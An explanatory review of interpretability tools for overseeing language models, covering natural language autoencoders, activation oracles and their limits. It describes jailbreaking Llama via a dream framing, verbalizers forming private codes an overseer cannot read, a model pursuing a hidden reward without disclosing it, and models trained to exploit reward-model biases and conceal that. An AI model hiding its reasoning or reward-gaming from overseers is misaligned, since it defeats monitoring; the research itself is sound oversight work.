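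The training questions did not cover the user's age or gender. Once the encoder had seen enough data, the decoder answered such questions about as well as LatentQA, a similar question-answering model that reads the whole activation. The list of concepts therefore kept most of what the decoder needed for that task, but it was not always easy to read. For one user whom the model took to be male, the relevant concepts were the names "Jeff" and "Luis".

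Other tests checked whether the decoder could reveal things the model would not report about itself. In one, researchers tricked Llama into giving dangerous instructions, for example by presenting them as part of a dream. They then asked the decoder what the model was thinking about and counted how often it mentioned the harmful action. The decoder mentioned it in 50% of the dream cases, compared with less than 30% for LatentQA or for asking Llama directly. For another trick, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the decoder's success rate, so the 16 concepts had left out something important. The scores for all methods are somewhat inflated, because the researchers used whichever of three phrasings worked best.

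In another test, they asked Llama for a very large prime number and included the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When they then asked how it found the answer, Llama often made up a clever calculation. The decoder revealed the shortcut much more often, particularly without the bottleneck, and LatentQA did nearly as well as the decoder without the bottleneck. The advantage seems to come from reading activations rather than from the list of concepts.

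The list lets a person check the decoder's answers. When asked about Llama's refusals of harmful requests, the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time, although Llama usually cited the user's safety. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label that included legal contexts. But the label also included full stops and references to future events, so the concept might be active on harmless requests too. A second example is more convincing. Llama often says that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and the decoder said about 30% of the time that the model was considering dates or times. Date-related concepts were active in over 90% of cases, and Meng and colleagues had already shown that suppressing date-related neurons corrects the mistake.

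A learned dictionary can be useful for this kind of checking even if it wasn't trained on behaviour. Huang, Choi and colleagues added the direction for a concept, such as oceans or denim, to Llama's activations and looked at which dictionary entries best matched it. Entries from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) were directly relevant more often than entries from the researchers' own encoder. The researchers suggest that ordinary SAEs may still provide the best dictionary.

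*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a post that accompanied the paper, proposes a different way to make the concepts useful to people. A person could replace the decoder, and training would reward the encoder for lists of concepts that help that person answer questions about the model. Because this would require far too many human answers, the post suggests using another language model in place of the person.

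## Whether a successful reconstruction shows that the description is true

NLAs write fluent English, so it is easy to take a high reconstruction score as evidence that a description is true. Spelled out, the reasoning is:

1. The reconstructor rebuilt the activation from the description alone.
2. Only a true description could have allowed that.
3. So the description is true.

A high FVE supports the first premise. The second premise is false, though a weaker version of it might be right.

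### A codebook that passes the test

Suppose two people act as the verbalizer and the reconstructor. They agree beforehand on a code that swaps every topic with another, so that "dogs" means baking recipes and "baking recipes" means dogs. Given the activation from a cake recipe, the first person writes "This text is about dogs". The second decodes "dogs" and rebuilds the activation of a baking recipe. Every reconstruction succeeds even though every sentence the first person writes is false.

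One can turn any honest pair into a pair like this without changing its score. Let V(h) be the honest description of an activation h, R(z) the vector that the honest reconstructor builds from a description z, and π the swap of topics. The dishonest verbalizer writes π(V(h)), and the dishonest reconstructor undoes the swap before it starts, which gives

R(π⁻¹(π(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

The two pairs rebuild every activation identically. If the honest pair has an FVE of 0.70, so does the dishonest one.

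An overseer reads the sentences as English and has no codebook, so they would mislead the overseer even if "dogs" means baking recipes in this code. One could argue that it does, which would make the sentences true. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Kevin Denamganaï applies to NLAs a similar idea from David Lewis's work on signalling, that a signal means whatever its users have settled on.

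A more promising reply is that real NLAs are unlikely to end up with such a code. The warm start and the penalty on the verbalizer both favour ordinary English, and the two halves would have to learn a code, whereas English already works. This reply replaces the second premise with a testable claim about what training tends to produce.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can pass the test without being true, even if nobody uses a code. They imagine an NLA that describes a state as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The vocabulary identifies the state, and may be enough to reconstruct it. The claim about softening bad news is about what the state does. If that claim adds nothing to the reconstruction, deleting it or replacing it with the false claim that the model is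 estimating the reader's social class would hardly change the score.

They contrast this with an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues (2025) on Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model seemed to arrive at Texas first and then at Austin. The researchers suppressed the feature for Texas and put in one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". If they had been wrong about what the Texas feature did, the answer would probably not have changed in this way. A reconstructor that recovered only "Texas" would score "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" equally, because both identify Texas, but only the first explains how the model got from Dallas to Austin.

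The example about bad news is an extreme case, as Šekrst and Geld acknowledge. What a state does can overlap with what it encodes. If the activation contains a plan to soften bad news, a description that mentions the plan should allow a better reconstruction than one that mentions only the vocabulary. They answer that a clause raises the score if it moves the reconstruction closer to the activation, whether or not the clause is true. They are right, but this doesn't show how often false clauses improve the reconstruction as much as true ones do.

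### Starting from false descriptions

Researchers have tried to produce something like the codebook by changing the warm start. They trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5 7B the same way, except that for one they told Claude to write descriptions that were related to the text but false. For a text about Latin American textile pictures, for example, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages.

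After the warm start, the NLA trained on false descriptions had an FVE of 0.33, compared with 0.61 for the control. Reinforcement learning then raised these scores to 0.68 and 0.70. Claude judged 99.3% of the claims made by the NLA trained on false descriptions to be implausible given the text.

This NLA may not have been using a code. Even when told to write only falsehoods, Claude almost always quoted the text's last word correctly, and its false statements often had roughly the right theme. The last word seems to matter a lot, since an NLA trained only on the final paragraph of Claude's descriptions, which covers the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. So a few true words may account for most of the FVE, in which case a high FVE still doesn't show that the other sentences are true.

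The control's descriptions were not very truthful either. Its share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning, while its FVE rose. In the NLA with the false start, the share rose from 0.08% to 0.7%. Both NLAs were small and trained on relatively little data, and Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 makes true claims much more often. But its FVE is only 0.61, so comparing it with the small NLAs also gives no reason to treat FVE as a measure of truth.

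The same researchers found that training does remove useless additions. In one run, every warm-start description ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", and the sentence disappeared within the first 12% of reinforcement learning. In another, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the descriptions. The share that mentioned Carthage fell to 9% after 100 rounds of training and to 0.6% after 200. Descriptions have a length limit, so a sentence that is the same for every activation wastes space. Training therefore discourages irrelevant content, which an overseer should welcome, but it doesn't discourage a false sentence that varies with the activation and helps to identify it.

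### Which claims the reconstruction depends on

If true claims make the reconstruction possible, changing one of them should make it worse. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested this on a released NLA for Qwen2.5 7B. The score was a rescaled cosine similarity:

r = (cos(ĥ, h) − c₀) / (1 − c₀)

Here c₀ is the average cosine between reconstructions and activations from unrelated positions, so r is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. The original descriptions had an average r of 0.84. A language model then picked out 1,517 specific claims and changed each to a conflicting one, leaving the rest of the description alone. Dingeto counted a claim as grounded if the change lowered r by more than a threshold. Only 2.1% of claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05, compared with 4.2% at 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10.

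These figures are lower bounds. In a control test with a topic that the activation did encode, the method detected it only 28% of the time. Descriptions also tend to repeat themselves, so when one claim is altered, the reconstructor may recover the same information from the others. But the method can also overestimate the share of grounded claims. An earlier editing model often rewrote more than the claim in question, which made that share look about seven times as high.

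The reconstruction seems to depend on the description's general meaning. Paraphrasing the description preserved 89% of the score, while hiding its content words left 4%. Dingeto attributes the weak grounding of details to the activation itself, because linear probes recovered specific facts about a third as well as they recovered the gist. But Nikolaou and colleagues proved that an activation almost surely determines its whole text, so the activation still contains the details that these methods couldn't find.

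Denamganaï tested whether a reconstructor can be used to distinguish true descriptions from false ones. The reconstructor rebuilt an activation from each of several descriptions, and the description whose rebuilt activation was closest to the real one won. The NLA's own description beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It won only 60.2% of comparisons against copies of itself in which another model had made one claim false, for instance by changing "trademark" to "copyright" in a description of a question about legal compliance. The 95% confidence interval for that figure is 47% to 73%, so the result is compatible with guessing.

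A little geometry helps to explain this. The reconstruction was already about 22 degrees away from the real activation. Changing one token moved it by 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. If one treats the angles as distances, Pythagoras' theorem gives the new error as

√(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06

The measured increase for the false copies was also 0.06 degrees. Light paraphrases that kept every claim increased the error by 1.78 degrees on average, about thirty times as much. The reconstructor was therefore more sensitive to changes in wording than to whether the claims were true.

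However, Denamganaï had to assume that the NLA's original descriptions were true. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that the source text failed to support 92.6% of the claims made by a released NLA for the same model. Many of the comparisons may therefore have been between two false descriptions, with no true one for the reconstructor to favor. Still, the false copies lost more often than copies with random word swaps did, so reconstruction may weakly favor true descriptions.

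### Private codes

Nobody knows exactly what an activation of a real language model encodes. Dingeto therefore trained small models on stories generated from a template, so that the correct description was known. Each story mentions a person, a place and an object, then an activity and something the person finds. Dingeto recorded the activation after the object but before the activity, so the activation could not contain information about how the story would end.

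In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The verbalizer instead wrote that she was at the market carrying a mirror, went on to paint, and found a shell. The reconstruction scored 0.94. The table shows the effect of changing each word.

| Word in the description | True of the story? | Drop in score when changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Yes | 0.01 |
| market | No | 0.10 |
| mirror | No | 0.11 |
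| paint | No | 0.14 |
| shell | No | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depended on three false words and hardly at all on the one true word. "Paint" had the largest effect, though the activation couldn't have contained the activity. The two halves of the NLA evidently used these words as a code, much like the people with the codebook. Such codes appeared in all five of Dingeto's ordinary training runs, which did not reward secrecy.

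To show that the code was private, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one trained separately, without this verbalizer's output. The share of coded claims that were grounded fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims stayed grounded. If the new reconstructor had just been worse, fewer true claims should have been grounded as well.

It is less clear whether large NLAs develop codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for steganography, the hiding of information in text that appears to say something else. They paraphrased the descriptions of Claude's activations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. None of these changes lowered FVE much, and the losses did not grow during training. Shortening the descriptions to a summary or removing their contradictions did lower it substantially, but those rewrites also removed information. Denamganaï found that a paraphrase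 by an outside model typically moved the reconstruction only 2.1% as far as substituting a description of a different conversation would. About 5% of paraphrases moved it more than 25% as far, and a person could not have identified them by reading.

These tests are good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording or order, but they would not necessarily detect the codebook. If "dogs" stands for baking recipes, a paraphrase might change it to "canines" and a translator to "chiens", and a reconstructor that knows both words would still rebuild the activation of a baking recipe. Detecting a code based on meaning requires comparing the descriptions with the text or using an independent reconstructor, as Dingeto did. Comparison with the text makes a complete codebook very unlikely in Anthropic's NLAs, because their claims about themes are usually true.

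### How often the claims are true

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check the claims that the Opus 4.6 NLA made about its input. About 64% of claims about themes were true, compared with 28% of those about named people and things, and 24% of those about details such as quotations. Most of the false claims were still related to the text. Given a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a particular chronicle that the passage did not mention.

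Two other results suggest that training somewhat favours true claims. Deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and true claims were more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading descriptions for their themes and trusting a specific claim more if it recurs. But the effect of deletion was noisy, so reconstruction is a poor test of any single claim.

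Šekrst and Geld interpret the deletion result differently. Among the false claims, deleting related ones hurt reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones. They argue that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the text's content, and that true claims help most because they are usually the closest. This seems right, but a claim that is close to the truth is still useful to an overseer who only wants to know the general subject, though much less useful to one who needs to know which person the model was representing.

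The rate of false claims in Anthropic's NLAs stayed roughly flat during training, although training might be expected to remove such claims if they contribute less to the reconstruction. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models and found that false and unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. FVE correlated at 0.78 to 0.96 with an index that combines such claims with faults in the writing. In four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, 76% to 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted. Some of these may have been reasonable statements about what the model predicted would come next, since the judge compared them only with the text so far.

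These descriptions were still informative. From them alone, another language model could pick the true continuation of the text out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. An example from Lek and colleagues suggests how false claims can help reconstruction. According to the source, Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA gave three contradictory real names, "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All are wrong, but two of the surnames resemble "Grizzell", so they may have helped the reconstructor produce a vector close to the real one.

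Reconstruction can also fail to reward a true claim. Lek and colleagues show that, when all activations have length 1, the lowest average error any reconstructor can achieve given a description z is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

where μ(z) is the average of the activations that fit the description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The statement "it is horizontal" rules out half of the possibilities, but left and right average to zero, as all four directions do. The lowest possible error is 2 with or without the statement, so training gives the verbalizer no reason to make it.

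### Steering a model by editing its description

A causal test provides better evidence than the reconstruction score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of the line, the NLA's description indicated that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and had the reconstructor build a vector from each version. They then added the difference between the two vectors, Δ, to the model's activation at that position:

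h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

When the steering strength α was 0.5 or more, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The researchers count the steering as successful only about half the time, because some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the one built from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

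In a second experiment, the user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the NLA's description to say that even numbers were penalised, then steered the model with the difference between the reconstructions from the original and edited descriptions. The model gave odd numbers much more often than it had before, and more often than when steered with a random vector. This result is harder to dismiss as priming, because the edit did not mention the answer the model then gave. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

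They conclude that the NLA had captured the model's belief about its reward. Šekrst and Geld propose a weaker reading, in which the added vector carries the content of the edit and the model responds as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers are penalised. On that reading, the experiment would show that the state affects the choice, but not whether the state is a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs.

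The weaker reading is safer, but steering rules out more than the reconstruction score can. If "mouse" had been a code word for something else, adding the vector would have pushed the model towards that other thing. The model moved towards mice, so the word had roughly its ordinary meaning for the reconstructor. This is evidence only about the words that the researchers edited. The steering worked even though the description of the couplet also mentioned a heading, "Foolish poetry!", and a line about painting in a white jacket, neither of which was in the prompt.

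### Making descriptions more accurate

An independent reconstructor can expose a private code, but it doesn't correct false descriptions. When Dingeto had a judge pick the most truthful of five descriptions, the share of false claims fell only from 74.7% to 68.8%. Rewarding the verbalizer directly for grounded claims increased the reward, but a separate check showed no increase in grounded claims. The verbalizer had learned to merge and rearrange its sentences in ways that scored higher.

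Another approach, from Lek and colleagues, is to give the reconstructor a noisy version of the activation as well as the description, and train it to remove the noise. Knowing that an activation is horizontal now helps, because it rules out the vertical candidates that the noise had left open. For Gemma 3 12B, this reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 77.8% to 60.8%, and the descriptions remained about as useful for answering questions. The share also fell for the other two models, to about 72%. But most claims were still unsupported or contradicted, and the new objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true either.

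In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Marco Bazzani and Dan Mossing rewarded truth explicitly. After the usual reinforcement learning, they trained their NLAs for another 50 rounds in which Claude Opus 4.8 also scored each description from 1 to 9 for accuracy. Claude compared each description with the text so far and with four continuations sampled from a model. The share of true claims about the text rose substantially. The only clear drawback was that the NLA became less likely to mention a concept that the researchers had added to the activation.

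They kept this phase short because rewarding accuracy throughout training made the descriptions vague. One text was about a Korean language event at Cornell. The ordinary NLA wrongly placed it at Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the NLA rewarded for accuracy throughout training described an academic event "involving Korean language or cultural participation". The vaguer description is true, but an auditor would learn less from it than from one that correctly named Cornell.

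Bazzani and Mossing also found that more training on reconstruction alone can make an NLA less useful. Results on all their evaluations improved during the first 100 rounds. After that, the NLAs became worse at revealing how Qwen had solved a mathematics problem and at conveying when a book was written, even though reconstruction kept improving. One possible reason is that the NLAs filled their descriptions with whatever helped the reconstructor most, such as quotations from the text. An NLA that received activations from 12 consecutive positions copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. A reconstructor that saw only the last 12 tokens of the text, without a description, reached an FVE of 0.64.

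A judge that rewards accuracy would not penalise such quotations, since they are true. Claude could not check claims about the model's inner state against the text, so the judge neither rewarded nor penalised them. The extra training therefore makes an NLA more reliable about the input, which an overseer can usually read anyway, but gives no direct reason to trust what the NLA writes about the model.

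## Facts about the input and facts about the model

A decoder gives an overseer more information than the target model's input text does only if it conveys privileged information, meaning information about the model that the text alone does not supply.

Suppose the text is "Alice is packing for her trip home", which mentions Alice but not France. If the model learned in training that this Alice is French, its activations may also represent France, and "the model believes Alice is French" would be privileged. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) use a similar example in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, but they count information as privileged only if one can get it by inspecting the model's internal state and not by prompting the model. (They are a different group from the Li and colleagues who tested generative classifiers.) Under their definition,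 the model's belief that Alice is French is not privileged if the model would state it when asked.

An activation depends only on the text and the model's weights, so any information in it that isn't in the text comes from the weights. A decoder that returns only the text leaves that information out.

### Asking questions about an activation

An NLA describes an activation without being told what to look for, while other verbalizers answer a question about the activation. *Patchscopes* (2024) copies an activation from the target model into a different prompt, such as "The name of the city is", and has a language model continue the text. This takes no training if that language model is the target model.

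Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA, which trains a copy of the target to answer questions about activations. Barez and colleagues explain that another language model writes the training data, which consists of prompts that give the target some attribute, such as a persona, and questions and answers about that attribute. The training procedure is called Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), and the trained verbalizer is often called LIT too.

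Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalizers of this kind on about a million examples, which also included yes-or-no classification and predicting nearby text. An activation oracle receives a question with placeholder tokens in it. If o is the oracle's own vector at a placeholder and h is the target's activation, the oracle continues with

o′ = o + ‖o‖ h/‖h‖

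This gives h the same length as o before adding it, so the oracle can read activations of any size.

All these verbalizers are language models with their own knowledge. If one correctly outputs that Alice is French, it may have read the target's belief, or it may have read only the name "Alice" and supplied her nationality itself.

### How far the text alone goes

Li and colleagues first checked whether the tests in earlier work required privileged information. The tests covered six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. In the currency test, the target model reads a text that mentions a country, and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency from the target's activations. As a baseline, Li and colleagues gave an ordinary copy of the model the text and the question, but no activations.

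On Llama 3.1 8B, the text-only baseline and LIT both had an average accuracy of 0.64, while Patchscopes averaged 0.38. On Ministral 8B, the baseline averaged 0.68, LIT 0.61, and Patchscopes 0.27. Patchscopes scored lowest on both models even though it gave one answer for each layer of the verbalizer and was marked correct if any of them was right.

A high score on these tests is therefore no evidence that a verbalizer conveys privileged information. LIT does use the activations, though, because it never sees the text and must get at least the name of the country from them.

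It might do this by recovering the text and then answering as any reader would. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct text from activations. They used it to reconstruct the test prompts from one layer's activations at every position, then gave each reconstruction to ordinary Llama with the question. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Question | Original text | Recovered text | LIT, from activations |
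|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 82 | 82 | 79 |
| Food's country | 58 | 59 | 45 |
| Athlete's position | 59 | 58 | 66 |
| Athlete's sport | 76 | 76 | 84 |
| Product's company | 67 | 68 | 67 |
| Star's constellation | 43 | 42 | 41 |
| Average | 64 | 64 | 64 |

The recovered text was as good as the original for this purpose. LIT did better on the two questions about athletes. The activations may contain something extra, or LIT may have benefited from being trained to answer briefly, since the researchers looked for the answer only in the first 20 tokens. With just one activation, which is all Patchscopes gets, the reconstructions were much worse, and answers based on them matched Patchscopes on only about half of the questions.

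This experiment rules out the argument that LIT performs too well to be using only the text. It doesn't show that LIT recovers the text as a step in answering.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, turned this two-step procedure into a standalone method. One model writes out a text of up to 64 tokens from its last activation, without seeing any question, and a second model answers questions from what the first one wrote. On Llama 3.1 8B the method scored 0.61, compared with 0.48 for LatentQA and 0.42 for an activation oracle. It had scored only 0.46 before the researchers rewarded the first model for texts that allowed correct answers. The same language model judged the answers in training and in the test, which may also have raised the method's score.

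A person can read the intermediate text to see whether a mistake came from reading the activation or from answering the question. But all the questions were about the source text. Regenerating the input seems to be a very good way to answer such questions, though an overseer could also answer them by reading the input.

### When the verbalizer and the target know different things

To separate the target's knowledge from the verbalizer's, Li and colleagues invented people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. They wrote biographies and interviews for these people and fine-tuned the target on them. The verbalizers had no access to this data, so they could get the facts only from the target's activations.

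In the first version, the attributes matched what one might guess from the names, and LIT's accuracy on countries was 72%. The researchers then shuffled the attributes among the people and trained a new target on them. LIT's accuracy on countries fell to 3%, and its answers fitted the original attributes better than the shuffled ones, though the new target had learned only the shuffled ones. In a third version, with made-up names and attributes, LIT and Patchscopes both scored zero.

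Those zeros are not very strong evidence, because the activations may not have held the facts in a form any reader could easily use. On a larger set of people with at most ten options per attribute, linear probes were right only 18% to 38% of the time.

The result of the reverse test is harder to explain away. Li and colleagues trained the verbalizer on the made-up people but used a target that had not been trained on them, so a faithful verbalizer would have had nothing to report. LIT still gave the "right" attribute 27% of the time on average, and Patchscopes 37%. When the target had been trained on these people, the averages were 24% and 35%. Training the target on the facts therefore made practically no difference to how often the verbalizers stated them.

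Some of these answers were probably lucky guesses from a short list, but all of them were false as statements about the target's knowledge. The test therefore shows that a verbalizer's correct answer, produced from a target's activations, is not enough to infer that the target has that knowledge.

The forum post *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes the same problem in a more realistic case. Qwen3 32B refuses to discuss some subjects that are sensitive in China, such as the 1989 events in Tiananmen Square, or gives false answers about them. An activation oracle produced the withheld information, but this could have come from the oracle's own training, since it was a fine-tuned Qwen3 that had learned the same history. An ordinary copy of Qwen that read only the conversation did about as well on most prompts, and the oracle sometimes disclosed more when it received no activations.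 Fine-tuning had apparently weakened the oracle's censorship.

Using a different model as the verbalizer would reduce this overlap and make the verbalizer's knowledge easier to tell apart from the target's. But a different model may read the target's activations less accurately than a copy of the target would. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that models trained to explain their own computations did so more accurately than other models, including more capable ones. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, its accuracy on the six kinds of fact was between 0% and 20%.

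### The same text in different models

Keeping the text and the verbalizer fixed while changing the target model controls for both the text and the verbalizer's knowledge. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, did this with four released NLAs. They used three fine-tuned copies of each NLA's target model, each of which would hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") but never output it. They gave every copy the same prompts, none of which contained any of the words, and left the verbalizers unchanged.

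At positions where the text was identical across copies, the descriptions named the copy's own secret word 12% to 25% of the time, and another copy's word at most 2.8% of the time. Each verbalizer's knowledge was also the same for all three copies, so the verbalizers must have read the words from the activations. The information arguably meets even the strict definition, since the copies had learned not to reveal the word when asked.

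Karvonen and colleagues found a smaller effect using their own invented people. The target model, fine-tuned on the biographies, read only "My name is" and a name, and an oracle that had never seen the biographies answered questions about the person. The oracle was right about 14% of the time for open models, compared with about 5% for an untrained verbalizer. With Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy reached 35%. These scores are low, but they suggest that Li and colleagues' results do not apply to every verbalizer.

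Secret words may be unusually easy to find. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained copies of Qwen3 8B to hide a word and found that linear probes could tell the copies apart by their activations, even when the user asked about something unrelated. The fine-tuning had changed the activations nearly everywhere. A belief that the model picked up from a few sentences of ordinary training data could be much harder to detect.

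Bersia and Gaintseva also trained oracles on the activations of these copies. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the hidden word 94% of the time, while oracles trained on a copy with the same hidden word named it only 35% of the time. Probes could still find the word inside these oracles. They may have failed to name it because it was present throughout their training and so never helped them choose between answers. Whatever the cause, when an oracle fails to report something, an overseer can't conclude that the activation lacks that information.

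The target's state on identical words can also differ because of what came earlier. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes pairs of problems in which one version leaves out a needed fact, such as the length of a swimming pool. The researchers collected 54 phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that the target wrote while working on both versions. For each phrase, they gave an oracle the activations from each version and asked whether information was missing. The oracle gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases.

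Yes-or-no answers may understate what an oracle can detect. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that oracles based on Qwen often answer "no" regardless of the question. When asked whether the target model was going along with the user's opinion, an oracle was right only half the time. But the probability it gave to "yes" separated the cases where the target was doing so from those where it wasn't fairly well (AUROC 0.83).

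### What a model infers but doesn't report

A model may also infer something from the text that it can't state when asked. Bazzani and Mossing built three tests of such latent knowledge in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. The answer to each is a fact that could help a model predict the next word: a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written (between 1700 and 1920), or the native language of someone writing an essay in English. They removed documents that stated or directly implied the answer.

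Qwen3 8B was asked for these facts in 32 wordings, each used once with the document and once with only an NLA's descriptions of Qwen's activations from a few random points in it. For almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions. So an overseer who relied on Qwen to read the documents would have learned more from its activations.

Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when both had only the text, so the descriptions could add less to its accuracy. The information was already in the text for a reader able to extract it. Whether a fact counts as privileged can therefore depend on who the overseer is, just as usable information depends on the reader in Xu and colleagues' measure.

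Even an overseer with a better reader might learn something about the model, such as that Qwen has worked out that the writer's first language is Thai. This is a fact about Qwen, whereas the writer's first language is a fact about the essay. The experiment suggests that Qwen makes such inferences but doesn't quite establish it, because the verbalizer, a trained copy of Qwen, could have recovered some of the writer's phrasing from the activations and made the inference itself. Qwen also received between 32 and 64 descriptions of each document, which amounts to many attempts at the question. A useful control would be to train another copy of Qwen to write similar descriptions from the text.

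A harder test is whether activations add anything once a strong model has the text. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected surprising behaviours from ordinary use and measured which prompt changes removed them. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a small program in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

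Claude Opus 4.8 had to predict from the transcript whether an edit would change the behaviour. Access to an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder did not improve its predictions for either of the two target models. The tools usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. Among the edits that changed the behaviour, the NLA described one as causing the other in only 0.6% of cases. Karvonen and colleagues limited the tools to reading because a predictor that could intervene on the model might simply run the experiment.

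This test is close to Woodward's what-if standard for explanations. By that standard, the tools here added no explanation beyond what a good reader could work out from the transcript. Activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with another prompt, as Bazzani and Mossing suggest.

### Regenerating text as practice

Recovering text may still help a verbalizer learn to read activations. In one of the training tasks for activation oracles, the oracle receives activations from up to 20 consecutive tokens and must predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after them. The task needs no labels, so the examples are unlimited. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, a post about the method, compares this task to pretraining, in which language models learn from large amounts of unlabelled text before they learn to answer questions.

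The 2025 study tested its effect on Qwen3 8B by training two oracles on 400,000 examples each. One was trained only on questions about system prompts and yes-or-no classifications. For the other, 60% of the examples involved predicting nearby text, so it had far fewer questions to learn from, but it did better on most of the evaluations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also cite this as evidence that learning to reconstruct the context makes oracles better at answering questions. But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of predicting preceding text from that of predicting following text, and some of the gain may come from training on more varied tasks.

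This gives regeneration a role in training but doesn't make it an explanation. An oracle can learn from the task how activations relate to words, then answer a question without writing out the input. The Helmholtz machine is partly similar, since it needs its generator only in training. Training on regeneration also doesn't seem strictly necessary. Oracles trained only on questions about system prompts could recover hidden facts roughly as well as the best earlier methods that read a model's internals.

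It can also teach an oracle the wrong way to answer questions. An oracle that is good at recovering nearby words can answer many questions by paraphrasing those words, as *Current activation oracles are hard to use* points out. Bauer and colleagues add that predicting the next words of a web page depends mostly on knowing the earlier ones and much less on knowing what the model is thinking. When they replaced the web pages with reasoning the target model had written, the oracle's score on their benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.274, where 0 is chance.

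Changing the questions produced a larger improvement. A language model split the target's written reasoning in two and wrote questions about the second part, chosen to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but possibly answerable from the target's activations on that text. Replacing only the LatentQA questions with these raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310.

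## What each method contributes to oversight

An overseer may have to find a problem nobody has thought of, predict how a model would act in other circumstances, or monitor the model while people use it. A tool can be good at one of these jobs and useless for another, so a comparison of decoders and probes has to consider each job separately.

### Finding problems nobody thought to ask about

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Nobody at Anthropic knew why, so there was no obvious property to train a probe for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read an NLA's descriptions of one such conversation and found repeated suggestions that the user's first language was really Russian. The suggestions appeared before the prompt mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

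The researchers then counted the names of languages in the descriptions of five conversations, in each of which the model switched to a different language. The language it eventually used appeared persistently well before the switch, while other foreign languages hardly appeared. The researchers suspected that someone might have translated foreign prompts in the training data into English but left the responses in the original language. They later found training examples of exactly this kind.

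This discovery was useful, but the researchers already knew about the behaviour and the NLA helped them find only its cause. Karvonen and colleagues, whose 2026 study tested predictions about edited prompts, also checked how hard the cause was to guess. They described the behaviour to two older Claude models, whose training data predated the NLA paper, and asked for five possible causes. Opus 4.1 named the faulty training data among its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in six of ten. For three other cases from the paper, both models named the right cause among their first three guesses in at least eight of ten attempts. The NLA's descriptions may still have saved time by giving the researchers a reason to check the training data first.

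A harder test is an auditing game, in which researchers train a model to hide something and an auditor has to find it. For one such game, Marks and colleagues first trained Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, which score responses during training. The study listed 52 supposed biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them and conceal that it was doing so. To win, an auditor has to discover that the model has learned that its odd habits exploit errors in reward models, not just notice the habits.

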